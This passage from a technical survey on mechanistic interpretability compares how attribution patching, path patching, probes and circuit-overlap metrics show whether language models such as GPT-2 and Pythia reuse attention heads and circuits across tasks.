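Here z is the head's output in the original run and z′ is the output the researcher would insert. A forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the original provide everything the formula needs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, study a version called edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connection from a component u to a later component v:

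EAP score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

The gradient is now with respect to v's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections, so testing each one by patching is expensive.

The estimate goes wrong where the loss is flat. Suppose a model has a single activation z and loss L = max(0, 1 − z), and z is 3 in the original run. The loss is 0, and changing z to 0 would raise it to 1. But the gradient at z = 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is (0 − 3) · 0 = 0. The same thing can happen when a language model gives an answer a probability so close to 1 that weakening one head slightly barely changes the loss, although replacing the head's output would change it noticeably. If the probabilities are closer to 1 for capitals than for languages, a head that matters for both could seem to matter only for languages.

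Hanna and colleagues repair this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors x of the original prompt with the vectors x′ of the altered one and runs the model on each blend:

EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

They use m = 5. In the one-activation model, where z is also the input, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at 0.6 and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.2 and the estimated effect is (0 − 3) · (−0.2) = 0.6. This is below the true value of 1, but the activation no longer looks irrelevant. With 100 points the estimate is 0.99.

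Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, including naming the country of a capital and naming the category of a word. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG didn't consistently estimate the size of the effects more accurately, and its advantage in finding the most important connections was mostly limited to the top 50. On the sentences about Mary and John, circuits built from either method's scores recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour, measured by logit difference, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 80%.

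Gradients may therefore be most useful for choosing which heads to test. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, use them this way for links between an ambiguous word and the context that resolves it. They rank each pair of a head and a link by gradient, then force only the top-ranked heads to attend to the relevant word and measure the change in accuracy. This cut the computation by more than 96%. The ranking's average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68 across their tests, where 1 would mean that it placed every useful pair above every other pair. They kept the intervention because the effect on accuracy may not be proportional to the change in a head's attention, and may even reverse as that change grows.

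### Three heads across seven constructions

To compare grammatical constructions head by head, Kumon and Yanaka generated pairs of sentences for seven filler-gap constructions and eight constructions with negative polarity items (words like "any" and "ever"). As a control, they used "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", where the related words are about as far apart as in the other sentences. Half of the 200 test examples for each construction used a separate vocabulary and template.

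Their score compares a sentence b, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", with a sentence s that has "that" in place of "who". A full stop, y, can follow b but not s. The researchers patch in both directions:

score = log [ p(y | b) / p(y | s) × p(y | s, patched from b) / p(y | b, patched from s) ]

Suppose the probability of a full stop is 0.4 after b and 0.1 after s. A patch with no effect scores log(4 × 0.1/0.4) = 0. A patch that swaps the two probabilities scores log(4 × 0.4/0.1) ≈ 2.77.

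In Pythia 1B, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out across the filler-gap constructions, while the capital-city control had a different pattern. The same three heads also scored highly on 20 naturally occurring sentences. The score for the residual stream at the final word rose sharply around layer 7, which fits the position of these heads. Kumon and Yanaka infer that early MLP blocks encode the role of the filler ("who"), the middle-layer heads carry this information to the verb, and later MLP blocks use it to produce the output.

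Kumon and Yanaka also found shared patterns in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and in Gemma 3 1B and 12B. In models with more layers, the important heads were in earlier layers. Checkpoints from Pythia's training give some evidence about how the sharing develops. Embedded questions such as "The man knows who…" are about 15 times as common in one English corpus as pseudo-clefts such as "Who the teacher liked is…". Residual-stream scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by training step 4,000, but scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. Both constructions ended up with the same pattern, which is consistent with Boguraev and colleagues' suggestion that rare constructions use mechanisms developed for common ones.

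The negative polarity constructions had no common pattern. In sentences with "No", some of the contributing attention outputs came from earlier layers, and the highest-scoring components for conditionals differed from those for superlatives. This makes the filler-gap result more convincing, because it shows that the method doesn't find sharing everywhere. It also eases the worry about answer types, because all eight negative polarity constructions ended in "any" or "ever" and still didn't share a head profile. Some of that worry remains, since most of the filler-gap sentences ended in a full stop and the capital-city control did not.

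Kumon and Yanaka then compared patching with DAS. The direction that DAS learned failed to generalise to the new vocabulary and templates, while the patching scores hardly changed. They conclude that DAS had probably overfitted, and note that Boguraev and colleagues' tests reused some output words. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier DAS results, but the comparison is uneven because a trained direction has to carry over from old sentences to new ones, whereas patching takes a fresh activation from each new pair. The stable patching scores show that the same heads matter for new words, but not that those heads represent the filler in the same way each time. When they applied DAS to individual heads instead of the whole attention output, its results came closer to those of patching.

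Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the outputs of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP. This benchmark checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Amplifying the heads improved or maintained accuracy in the filler-gap categories, including on types of gap that they hadn't used to find the heads. Because BLiMP scores whole sentences, a general preference for full stops is a less likely explanation.

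But accuracy also rose in other categories, including negative polarity. For subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences with a distracting phrase between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. If so, what the seven constructions share isn't specific to filler-gap sentences. Amplifying three other middle-layer heads by the same factors would help show how much of the gain depends on these particular heads. Amplifying corresponding heads in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B raised accuracy on an inference benchmark only from 52.3% to 54.9%, which is weak support because guessing would score about 50%.

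### Probing the output of each head

Researchers can also train a probe on each head's output. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) gave four Llama and Qwen models sentences with two names blanked out and asked them to fill in the blanks. They recorded every head's contribution to the residual stream just before the model produced the second name, then trained linear probes on these contributions to identify the relation between the names, such as parent and child.

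The probes reached 91.09% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, with five relations to choose from and five training examples of each. Probes on the attention state as a whole reached 86.79%, so separating the heads preserved useful information. When Popovič and Färber kept only what the heads had read from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to 64.59%. Much of the information about the relation must have come from elsewhere in the prompt.

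On a harder test with 16 relations, average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranged from 67% to 72% across the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to but 40% for "part of". Probes tended to be more precise on relations where they relied on fewer heads.

To find out which heads a probe relied on, Popovič and Färber calculated a HeadScore:

HeadScore = Σ ΔWₘ · xₘ

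Each xₘ is one number from the head's output, and ΔWₘ is the probe's weight on that number for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. Popovič and Färber stress that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the computation inside the language model. As with any probe, the language model may never use the information the probe reads.

HeadScores are useful for finding where information about relations appears, but a high score for two relations isn't evidence that the head does the same job for both. The probe's task is to tell relations apart, so a head scores highly when its output differs between them. A head that scores highly for both "child" and "spouse" may be writing something different for each.

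### What a matching head profile shows

Similar single-head patching profiles for two relations are evidence that the relations don't simply rely on separate heads. Kumon and Yanaka's filler-gap results are an example. The evidence is stronger when the profiles stay the same with new words and templates, and when a control of similar length has a different profile.

Bair and colleagues also found "universal" heads, whose removal damaged many capabilities at once. Such heads can make the profiles of two relations correlate. Suppose four heads score (8, 1, 0, 0) on capitals and (8, 0, 1, 0) on languages. The correlation is 0.98, but it falls to −0.5 without the first head, which dominates both profiles. A researcher should therefore score the same heads on unrelated tasks, exclude the heads that matter for all of them, and check whether the two relations' profiles still correlate.

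A match that passes this check still supports only the claim of **same location**, at the level of heads instead of layers. A profile gives each head a single score per relation, so head 13.31 can have the same score for two relations even if it attends to different words in each, copies different information from them, or passes its output to different MLP blocks.

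## What the heads read, where they look and what they pass on

A head's weights are the same for every prompt, so if head 13.31 does different work for sports and for countries, the difference must come from the vectors it receives or from what later components do with its output. Researchers can narrow down the source by splitting the head's computation into two parts, then testing its connections to other components one at a time.

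### Where a head looks and what it copies

Take a head at the last position of a prompt. It multiplies the vector there, x_end, by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector xₖ at each position k by two other matrices to get a key and a value:

q = x_end · W_Q,  keyₖ = xₖ · W_K,  vₖ = xₖ · W_V

The query and the keys determine where the head looks:

scoreₖ = (q · keyₖ) / √d,  Aₖ = exp(scoreₖ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

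Here d is the number of entries in the query, and the attention shares Aₖ add up to 1. The values determine what the head copies from those positions, because its output is the weighted sum given earlier, a_h = Σₖ Aₖ · vₖ · W_O.

An attention head's query-key part determines where it looks, and its value-output part determines what it passes on. Either behavior can differ between two relations. In "The capital of France is" and "The language of France is", a head might attend from "is" to "France" both times. But "capital" and "language" come before "France", so earlier layers may already have added different information to the vector at "France", and the head could copy something about Paris in one prompt and something about French in the other. Another head might copy in the same way for both relations but from different words.

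The query-key part can also respond to several unrelated pairs of features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ahmad and colleagues that a single head can carry out several independent computations, which interventions can activate or suppress along individual directions. Two relations could therefore depend on the same head but use different parts of it.

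### Swapping queries, keys and values

Patching a head's whole output doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher can instead replace only the queries, only the keys or only the values with those from another prompt, and recompute the head's output. They can also freeze the attention pattern, keeping the original shares Aₖ while the values change. Any effect that remains must then come from what the head copies.

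In the earlier prompts, Lina is red and Niko is blue. In the models discussed here, no position can use information from later text, so the vectors at "red" and "blue", along with their keys and values, don't depend on which person the question later names. So only the query can move the head's attention from one colour to the other.

In an invented example, the head gives "red" an attention score of 3 and "blue" a score of 1 when the question is about Lina, and the reverse when it is about Niko. If no other word gets attention, "red" receives 0.88 of the head's attention in the Lina prompt and "blue" receives 0.12. If full attention to "red" would add 4 to the gap between the right and wrong logits in that prompt, and full attention to "blue" would subtract 4, the head adds about 3 to the gap (0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 4).

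Suppose the same head gives the country 0.75 of its attention in both "The capital of France is" and the matching Italy prompt. The value at "France" adds 4 to the gap between "Paris" and "Rome", and the value at "Italy" subtracts 4. On the France prompt, the head again contributes 0.75 × 4 = +3.

| Taken from the other prompt (invented results) | Contribution, colour of Lina | Contribution, capital of France |
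|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3 | +3 |
| Whole head output | −3 | −3 |
| Queries only | −3 | +3 |
| Keys only | +3 | +3 |
| Values only | +3 | −3 |

The head has the same patching score for both relations, but the score depends entirely on where the head attends for one relation and on what it copies for the other.

In a real model both usually change together, and the separate effects needn't add up to the whole. Before multiplication by W_O, the change in a head's output is

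Δ(A·v) = ΔA·v + A·Δv + ΔA·Δv

The last term appears only when both the pattern and the values change. It is negligible for very small changes, and Shu uses the formula without it.

In prompts like the one about Lina and Niko, Shu also set to zero what a late attention layer read from a candidate answer, without changing the attention pattern. On average, this increased the right colour's lead when the fact about the queried person came first, and reduced it when that fact came second. The difference between the two orders was clear in all three models, although in Qwen2.5-1.5B the reduction alone was not distinguishable from zero. The same source of information can therefore help or hurt depending on the order of the facts, even within one relation.

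### Testing one connection

Path patching measures how much one component (the sender) affects the answer through another (the receiver). *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a version with four runs of the model. For example, the sender might be a head M at the word "is", and the receiver a later MLP block P at the same position.

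1. Run "The capital of France is" and store every activation.
2. Run "The capital of Italy is" and store every activation.
3. Run the Italy prompt again with M's output from the France prompt. Hold all later heads and MLP blocks at their stored Italy values, except P, which recomputes its output from the changed residual stream. Store P's new output.
4. Run the Italy prompt once more, replacing only P's output with the one from step 3. Let the later layers compute as usual and measure the gap between "Paris" and "Rome".

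Step 3 holds everything else fixed, so any change in the gap must have come through the path from M to P. If the receiver is a head, the researcher can let the change affect only its queries, only its keys or only its values.

The researcher then repeats the procedure with "The language of France is" and "The language of Italy is". Suppose patching all of head M recovers 40% of the gap for both relations, and path patching gives the results below.

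| Connection (invented results) | Recovery, capital | Recovery, language |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLP block at the country → values of M | 38% | 37% |
| M → MLP block P | 33% | 2% |
| M → MLP block Q | 3% | 31% |
| M → logits directly | 4% | 5% |

Both relations rely on the same early block, and M carries its information to "is". After that, they use different blocks. Block P is probably involved in finding the capital, and block Q in finding the language. The relations share only the first part of a route, which is less than the claim of **same route** requires. Editing M would affect both relations, but editing P would mostly affect capitals.

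Testing every pair of components this way would take very many runs. Merullo and colleagues instead worked backwards, first finding the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits and then the heads that most affected those heads. They let MLP blocks recompute throughout, so a connection they report between two heads may pass through an MLP block.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Same but Different* that the circuit a researcher finds depends heavily on how the prompts in each pair differ. The France and Italy prompts both concern capitals, so a head that only carries the information "this is about a capital" will have nearly the same output in both, and patching it will do almost nothing. To find such a head, the researcher needs to pair "The capital of France is" with "The language of France is".

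### Names and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to compare two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first was the earlier task with two names, using sentences such as "Matthew and Robert went to school. Robert gave a ring to". The model always preferred the right name. In the second task, the prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always chose one of the three listed colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

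Merullo and colleagues found similar steps in both tasks.

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Heads that respond to the second "Robert" | Largely the same heads, responding to the second "pencil" |
| Steer the copying heads | Three inhibition heads signal which name to avoid | Three content-gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads, which make whatever they attend to more likely | Mostly the same mover heads |
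| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Head 19.1 is almost inactive |

Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each step and counted 32 heads across the two circuits. Of these, 25 (78%) belonged to both. The other seven were the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head from the names task, and the three content gatherers from the colours task.

Stopping the content gatherers from attending to the relevant words of the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers in this way left accuracy at 49.9%, so the content gatherers seem to carry nearly all the information about which object the question refers to.

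The mover heads do the same copying in both tasks, but different heads control their queries in each. The signals from those heads mark what to avoid in one task and what to look for in the other. The 78% figure doesn't reflect these differences, because a head counts as shared if it matters for both tasks, whatever controls it.

### Repairing the colours task

On the colours task, the three inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and slightly lowered the model's performance. Merullo and colleagues forced them and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

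| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes, but the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, which makes the rise in accuracy less impressive. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours was bound to help.

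The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. On examples the model had already answered correctly, their attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The circuit for names predicts both changes. Heads with a larger direct effect on the answer before the intervention also tended to gain more from it (rank correlation 0.69). The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads seems to work in both tasks, even though the tasks use very different words and sentence structures.

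However, GPT-2 Medium doesn't normally use this connection to choose a colour, so the intervention shows only that the model has a part it could reuse. The connection resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, although the intervention activates heads that are known to work this way in another task. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would help show how much the result depends on the inhibition heads.

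### One head steered by queries and fed by values

Merullo and colleagues also traced "The capital of … is" for 47 countries. Seven heads moved information from the country to "is", and four of them were mover heads in both other tasks. Those four are 57% of the heads that carry the answer but only 25% of the circuit's 16 components, because many of the others are early MLP blocks.

Head 19.15, one of the four, is a real example of the difference shown in the first invented table. On the names task, path patching to the queries of a group of mover heads that included 19.15 revealed the inhibition heads, which influence where the group attends. On capitals, the values at the country's position mattered most, and these depended mainly on early MLP blocks. The head copies an answer in both tasks, but the answer depends mainly on which word it attends to in the names task and on what the vector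 at the country's position contains in the capitals task.

Whether this counts as a shared mechanism depends on how much of the process the claim covers. It is reasonable to say that GPT-2 Medium uses head 19.15 to copy both names and capitals, but not that it finds them in the same way, because most of the processing needed to find a capital happens before head 19.15 reads the country.

The copying isn't completely general either, because a head with the same role across tasks can still treat particular words differently. On the colours task, head 19.15 often attended to "brown" and promoted it when another colour was the answer, which caused many of the model's errors.

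### Similar circuits without shared heads

The overlap was weaker in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the logits for each task in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. This analysis was preliminary and did not compare whole circuits.

The functions were more stable than the heads. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten heads for names acted as mover heads on both tasks, and one acted as a negative mover head on both, although none was in the top ten for colours. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more paths through them, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads. If so, tasks may share individual heads less often in today's much larger models than in GPT-2 Medium.

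Zhang and colleagues found an even clearer case of mechanisms that are similar but not shared. They studied the names task in GPT-2 Small, a mainly English model, and in a Chinese model with the same architecture. Both models detected the repeated name, inhibited attention to it and copied the other name. The models share no weights, so they must have learned this procedure separately. A single model could in principle also learn the same procedure twice, in different heads, so researchers have to check which components carry out the steps.

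Zhang and colleagues found components shared between English and Chinese in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. They recorded how often each head contributed strongly to the computation, and these frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages on the names task. The correlation was 0.48 between the English names task and an English past-tense task, which suggests that some heads are active in most tasks. Path patching and tests of individual heads showed that most of the important heads had the same roles in both languages, which the correlation alone couldn't establish.

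English marks the past tense on the verb ("walked"), but Chinese doesn't. On the past-tense task, head 21.3 in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct copied the verb in both languages, while head 19.4, which promotes past-tense forms, was frequently active only in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model adds language-specific components to a largely shared circuit.

### What overlapping heads attend to in 29 languages

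*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares subject-verb agreement more broadly, across six models and 29 languages. Given a verb's infinitive and a pronoun, the model has to produce the matching present-tense form. In the tested cases, 24 of the languages change the verb to match the subject, English does so only in the third-person singular ("she speaks"), and four don't.

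They patched one head at a time between prompts with different pronouns and compared the resulting head profiles. Profiles were more similar between two languages that conjugate verbs than between one that does and one that doesn't. English's profile was more similar to those of the conjugating languages when the prompt required a form like "speaks". This change within a single language is good evidence that the similarity depends partly on the grammatical operation.

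Gidi and colleagues then looked at where the heads attend just before the model produces the verb's ending. For each pair of languages, they took the heads among the 20 most important in both and measured the share of attention each head gave to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. These shares had an average similarity of about 0.93 between the two languages.

This goes beyond a matching head profile, but a description with only three numbers is quite coarse. The shares below are averaged over the top heads and use the same patching measure for both groups.

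| Group of languages | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugating | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Non-conjugating | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

Gidi and colleagues describe these two groups as clearly different, yet the cosine similarity between the two rows is 0.98. In both rows, most of the attention goes to "everything else", which makes almost any two profiles look alike. Averages also hide differences between individual heads, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with 0.93. The higher attention to the pronoun is more informative than the overall similarity, since the pronoun determines the verb's form. Comparing the same heads on an unrelated task would provide a useful baseline for the 0.93.

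Attention shares also don't show what a head copies. A head could attend to "she" in two languages but copy its number in one and its person in the other. The main comparison of head profiles uses absolute values, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only how attention routes the information, and that MLP blocks may do important processing afterwards.

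### Relations stated in a text

An experiment that keeps the answer fixed can distinguish a head that carries the relation from one that carries the answer. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B short texts that state several facts about several people or objects. For example, Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each place has a person index and a relation index, which number the people and relations in the order the text introduces them, so both of Berlin's indices are 2.

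Dai and colleagues used a form of linear regression to read both indices from a few directions in the middle layers. The places formed a rough grid when plotted along the two main directions, with one cell for each combination of person and relation. The question after the text, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to", gave an example instead of naming the relation. Shifting the relation index inside the model made the original answer less likely and the answer for the next relation more likely. Changes along random directions had little effect on accuracy. The relations in a text therefore seem to share a representation, in which each relation is a position along a common axis.

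To find the heads that carry the relation index, Dai and colleagues built a second version of each text with the places swapped. In the second version of our example, Sean was born in Perm and lives in Phoenix, and Jose was born in Berlin and lives in Austin. The question and its answer, Berlin, stay the same, but "Sean to Perm" now refers to the place of birth.

They took the output of one head at the final "to" in the second version, patched it into the first, and calculated

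score = (logit of "Berlin" after patch − logit before) / logit before

If a head carried only the finished answer, the patch would change little, because both versions have the same answer. If it carried the relation index, the patch would point the model towards Jose's birthplace, which is Austin in the first version, and "Berlin" should become less likely. Ordinary patching between France and Italy lacks this matched control.

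A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had high scores. Dai and colleagues then removed heads in order of score, replacing each one's output with its average. Accuracy dropped sharply, far more than when they removed random heads.

The patching result is stronger evidence about relations than the removal result. Most random heads probably matter little for any question about the text, so removing them is a weak comparison. The high-scoring heads might also be needed to read the example or find Jose. A stricter comparison would remove heads that are equally influential on another task with similar texts. Dai and colleagues didn't trace the circuit in detail, so it's unclear which components write the index and which use it to retrieve Berlin.

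The meaning of the index is also somewhat uncertain. It follows the order of the text, so the heads might track "the second fact given about a person" instead of "lives in". Dai and colleagues found that the grid remained when they shuffled or deleted later facts, and that relations with similar meanings had similar positions, so text order probably doesn't fully explain the index. But if these heads identify a fact by its place in a scheme based on the text, they may have little to do with how the model retrieves a capital from its weights.

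### One direction with opposite effects

As mentioned at the start, Shu's direction for how two colours combine had opposite effects in two kinds of prompt. Simple arithmetic helps explain how this can happen.

The direction is largely the same whether the question is about Lina or Niko. Suppose Lina is red and Niko is blue, and adding the direction raises the logit of "red" relative to "blue" by 0.1 in both cases. This helps when the question is about Lina and hurts equally when it is about Niko, so the average effect on choosing the right colour is zero. Now suppose later layers respond more strongly to the direction when the question is about Lina, so that "red" gains 0.3 for Lina and 0.1 for Niko. The average effect is (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = +0.1. If the two gains are swapped, it is −0.1. The added vector is identical each time, so the sign depends only on how later layers respond. Shu derives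 the general result for small changes to the direction.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vector increased the right answer's average lead by 0.00304 in the orange-and-purple prompts and reduced it by 0.00223 in the red-and-blue ones. Both effects are statistically distinguishable from zero but far too small to change many answers. The sign did not reverse in GPT-2 Small or Llama-3.2-1B. Because the prompts and the answer words changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Shu's study is a single-author preprint, and the result needs replication.

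Shu examined how later components can produce such differences by changing the direction while holding selected late attention layers, selected late MLP blocks, both or neither at their original outputs. Comparing the four results separates the effect by the components it passes through. The figures below are in thousandths of a logit per unit of change.

| Path of the effect | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
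|---|---|---|
| Neither selected set | +4.165 | −0.685 |
| Selected attention layers only | +4.200 | −12.683 |
| Selected MLP blocks only | −2.540 | −0.065 |
| Both selected sets | −0.633 | +6.008 |
| Total | +5.193 | −7.425 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, paths through both sets cancel almost half of the negative effect that passes through attention alone. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP blocks work against the other paths. A different prompt could plausibly change the balance enough to reverse the total effect, but Shu didn't run this experiment on the prompts where the reversal occurred.

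Finding one direction that represents France in both the capital and language prompts would be only part of the evidence for a shared mechanism. A researcher would also have to show that the same heads carry it from "France" to "is", that the same later components use it, and that it favours the answer for France in both cases. The last check requires keeping the sign of each effect, because Shu's direction would have similar absolute scores in both kinds of prompt even though it helps the right answer in one and hurts it in the other.

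## Comparing whole circuits across relations

Path patching is slow to use on many relations, so researchers often find each relation's circuit by keeping the components or connections that score highest under a method such as EAP-IG. Given one circuit for capitals and another for languages, they can count the components or connections the two share, test whether the model can still handle one relation with only the other's circuit intact, or remove each circuit and see which relation the model gets worse at.

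### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard index:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the capital and language circuits contain 100 components each. If they share 60, together they contain 140 distinct components, and their overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43.

Two random circuits of this size would have 10 components in common on average (100 × 100/1,000) and 190 between them, so their expected overlap is about 0.05. If each circuit contains a fraction p of the model, the expected overlap is roughly p/(2 − p), which rises to 0.14 for circuits that contain a quarter of the model.

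Two circuits can easily exceed this chance level because some components are used in every task. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 components belong to every circuit, and the other 60 in each circuit are chosen at random. Two circuits will then share about 44 of the 156 components that appear in either one, an overlap of 0.28. This is more than five times the chance level, even though the two tasks share nothing beyond what all tasks share.

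Overlap also falls when circuits differ in size. If the language circuit contained all 100 components of the capital circuit plus 300 others, the overlap would be 100/400, or 0.25. Recall measures the share of one circuit that the other contains. In this example, the language circuit's recall of the capital circuit would be 1.

### Running one relation on another's circuit

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit works on its own. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", but replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". If m is the gap between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome",

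faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

Here m_full comes from the intact model on the France prompt and m_corrupted from the intact model on the Italy prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the intact model's gap, and 0 means that the circuit's gap is no larger than the one on the corrupted prompt.

Cross-task faithfulness uses the same formula with another relation's circuit. Suppose the gap is +4 on the France prompt and −4 on the Italy prompt. With only the language circuit intact, the gap is +2. The language circuit's faithfulness on capitals is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

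In this test, all the activations come from capital prompts. The language circuit supplies only a list of connections to leave intact, so a high score shows that those connections can carry most of what the model needs to find a capital. It doesn't show that each component does the same work for both relations, as head 19.15 in GPT-2 Medium illustrates.

A large circuit also has an advantage, since the whole model would score 1 on every task. A circuit can also score well on a second task because its own task includes the second one. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer to edit strings and found a circuit for each operation. The circuits for repeating a string, for repeating its last symbol and for swapping its first and last symbols were highly faithful on plain copying. This makes sense because each operation involves copying most of the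 string.

Components that work against the right answer cause another problem. In an invented example, heads P and Q each add 2 to the gap and head N subtracts 2, so the full model's gap is 2. For simplicity, the corrupted gap is 0 and heads outside the circuit contribute nothing.

| Heads kept intact (invented results) | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and N | 2 | 1 |
| P only | 2 | 1 |
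| P and N | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 4 | 2 |

A circuit with P alone gets a perfect score, although it lacks two of the three heads that matter. Adding N makes the circuit more complete but lowers its score to 0. The negative mover head in the names task is a real example of a head like N.

### Removing another task's circuit

The specificity gap tests what happens when a circuit is missing:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

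Suppose removing the capital circuit lowers a model's accuracy on capitals by 50 percentage points, and removing the circuits for languages, addition and verb agreement lowers it by 46, 44 and 48 points. The average drop for the other three circuits is 46 points, 4 less than for the capital circuit. The capital and language circuits might overlap heavily, but the damage from removing the addition circuit suggests that the overlap consists mostly of components that every task needs.

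### Capitals, countries and categories

Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuit overlap with cross-task faithfulness in GPT-2 Small. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found that was at least 85% faithful. One task was to name the country of a given capital ("Tirana, the capital of"), and another was to name the capital of a given country ("Albania, whose capital").

These two circuits had high overlap in both components and connections, and each was faithful on the other's task. The circuits for three versions of a task about numbers, such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, were also faithful on one another's tasks. Most other pairs had cross-task faithfulness near zero, although every pair had a component overlap of at least 0.25. The overlap in connections was often between 0.05 and 0.15 for unrelated tasks, compared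 with about 0.4 for related ones.

The results for hypernymy, the task of naming a word's category, were harder to interpret. Its circuit shared many components with the circuits for both capital tasks. Hanna and colleagues suggest this is because all three tasks retrieve a property of a word. But the circuits didn't share especially many connections, and they weren't equally useful for each other's tasks. The table compares hypernymy with finding a capital's country, and also compares two versions of the number task.

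| Circuits compared | Component overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy and capital to country | 0.58 | 0.61 for the hypernymy circuit on capitals, 0.2 in reverse |
| Number task with prices and with sequences | 0.64 | High in both directions |

The two pairs of circuits overlap to a similar degree, but only the circuits in the second pair can each perform the other's task. The hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others and was also moderately faithful on verb agreement and a test of gender bias. Its score of 0.61 may therefore reflect its size more than any specific link between hypernymy and capitals.

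Across all pairs, component overlap and cross-task faithfulness correlated at 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common are bound to fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones are bound to succeed. Moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. One reason is that overlap counts every component equally, even though a few, often including the connection from the input to the first MLP block, matter far more than the rest.

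### Grammar, facts and reasoning

GPT-2 Small is old and very small. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) repeated the comparison in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to find out whether models separate formal tasks, which concern the form of language, from functional ones, which use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks included verb agreement, hypernymy and forming the plural of invented words. The functional tasks included capitals, the names task, the coloured objects task and tracking which object is in which box.

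The circuits contained between 0.71% and 3.00% of the model's connections on average. The table gives the median results.

| Tasks compared | Overlap in connections | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Almost all the overlaps were significantly above chance for circuits of this size, but they hardly separated the two groups. Capital-to-country and country-to-capital again stood out, with an overlap of 0.43. The names, coloured objects and box tasks overlapped by 0.27 on average, which is consistent with the shared copying heads that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium.

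Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks. Nearly all the connections shared by every circuit ran between MLP blocks, throughout the model's layers. General components like this common network make the chance level too low a standard. The circuits also overlapped outside it, since excluding it reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

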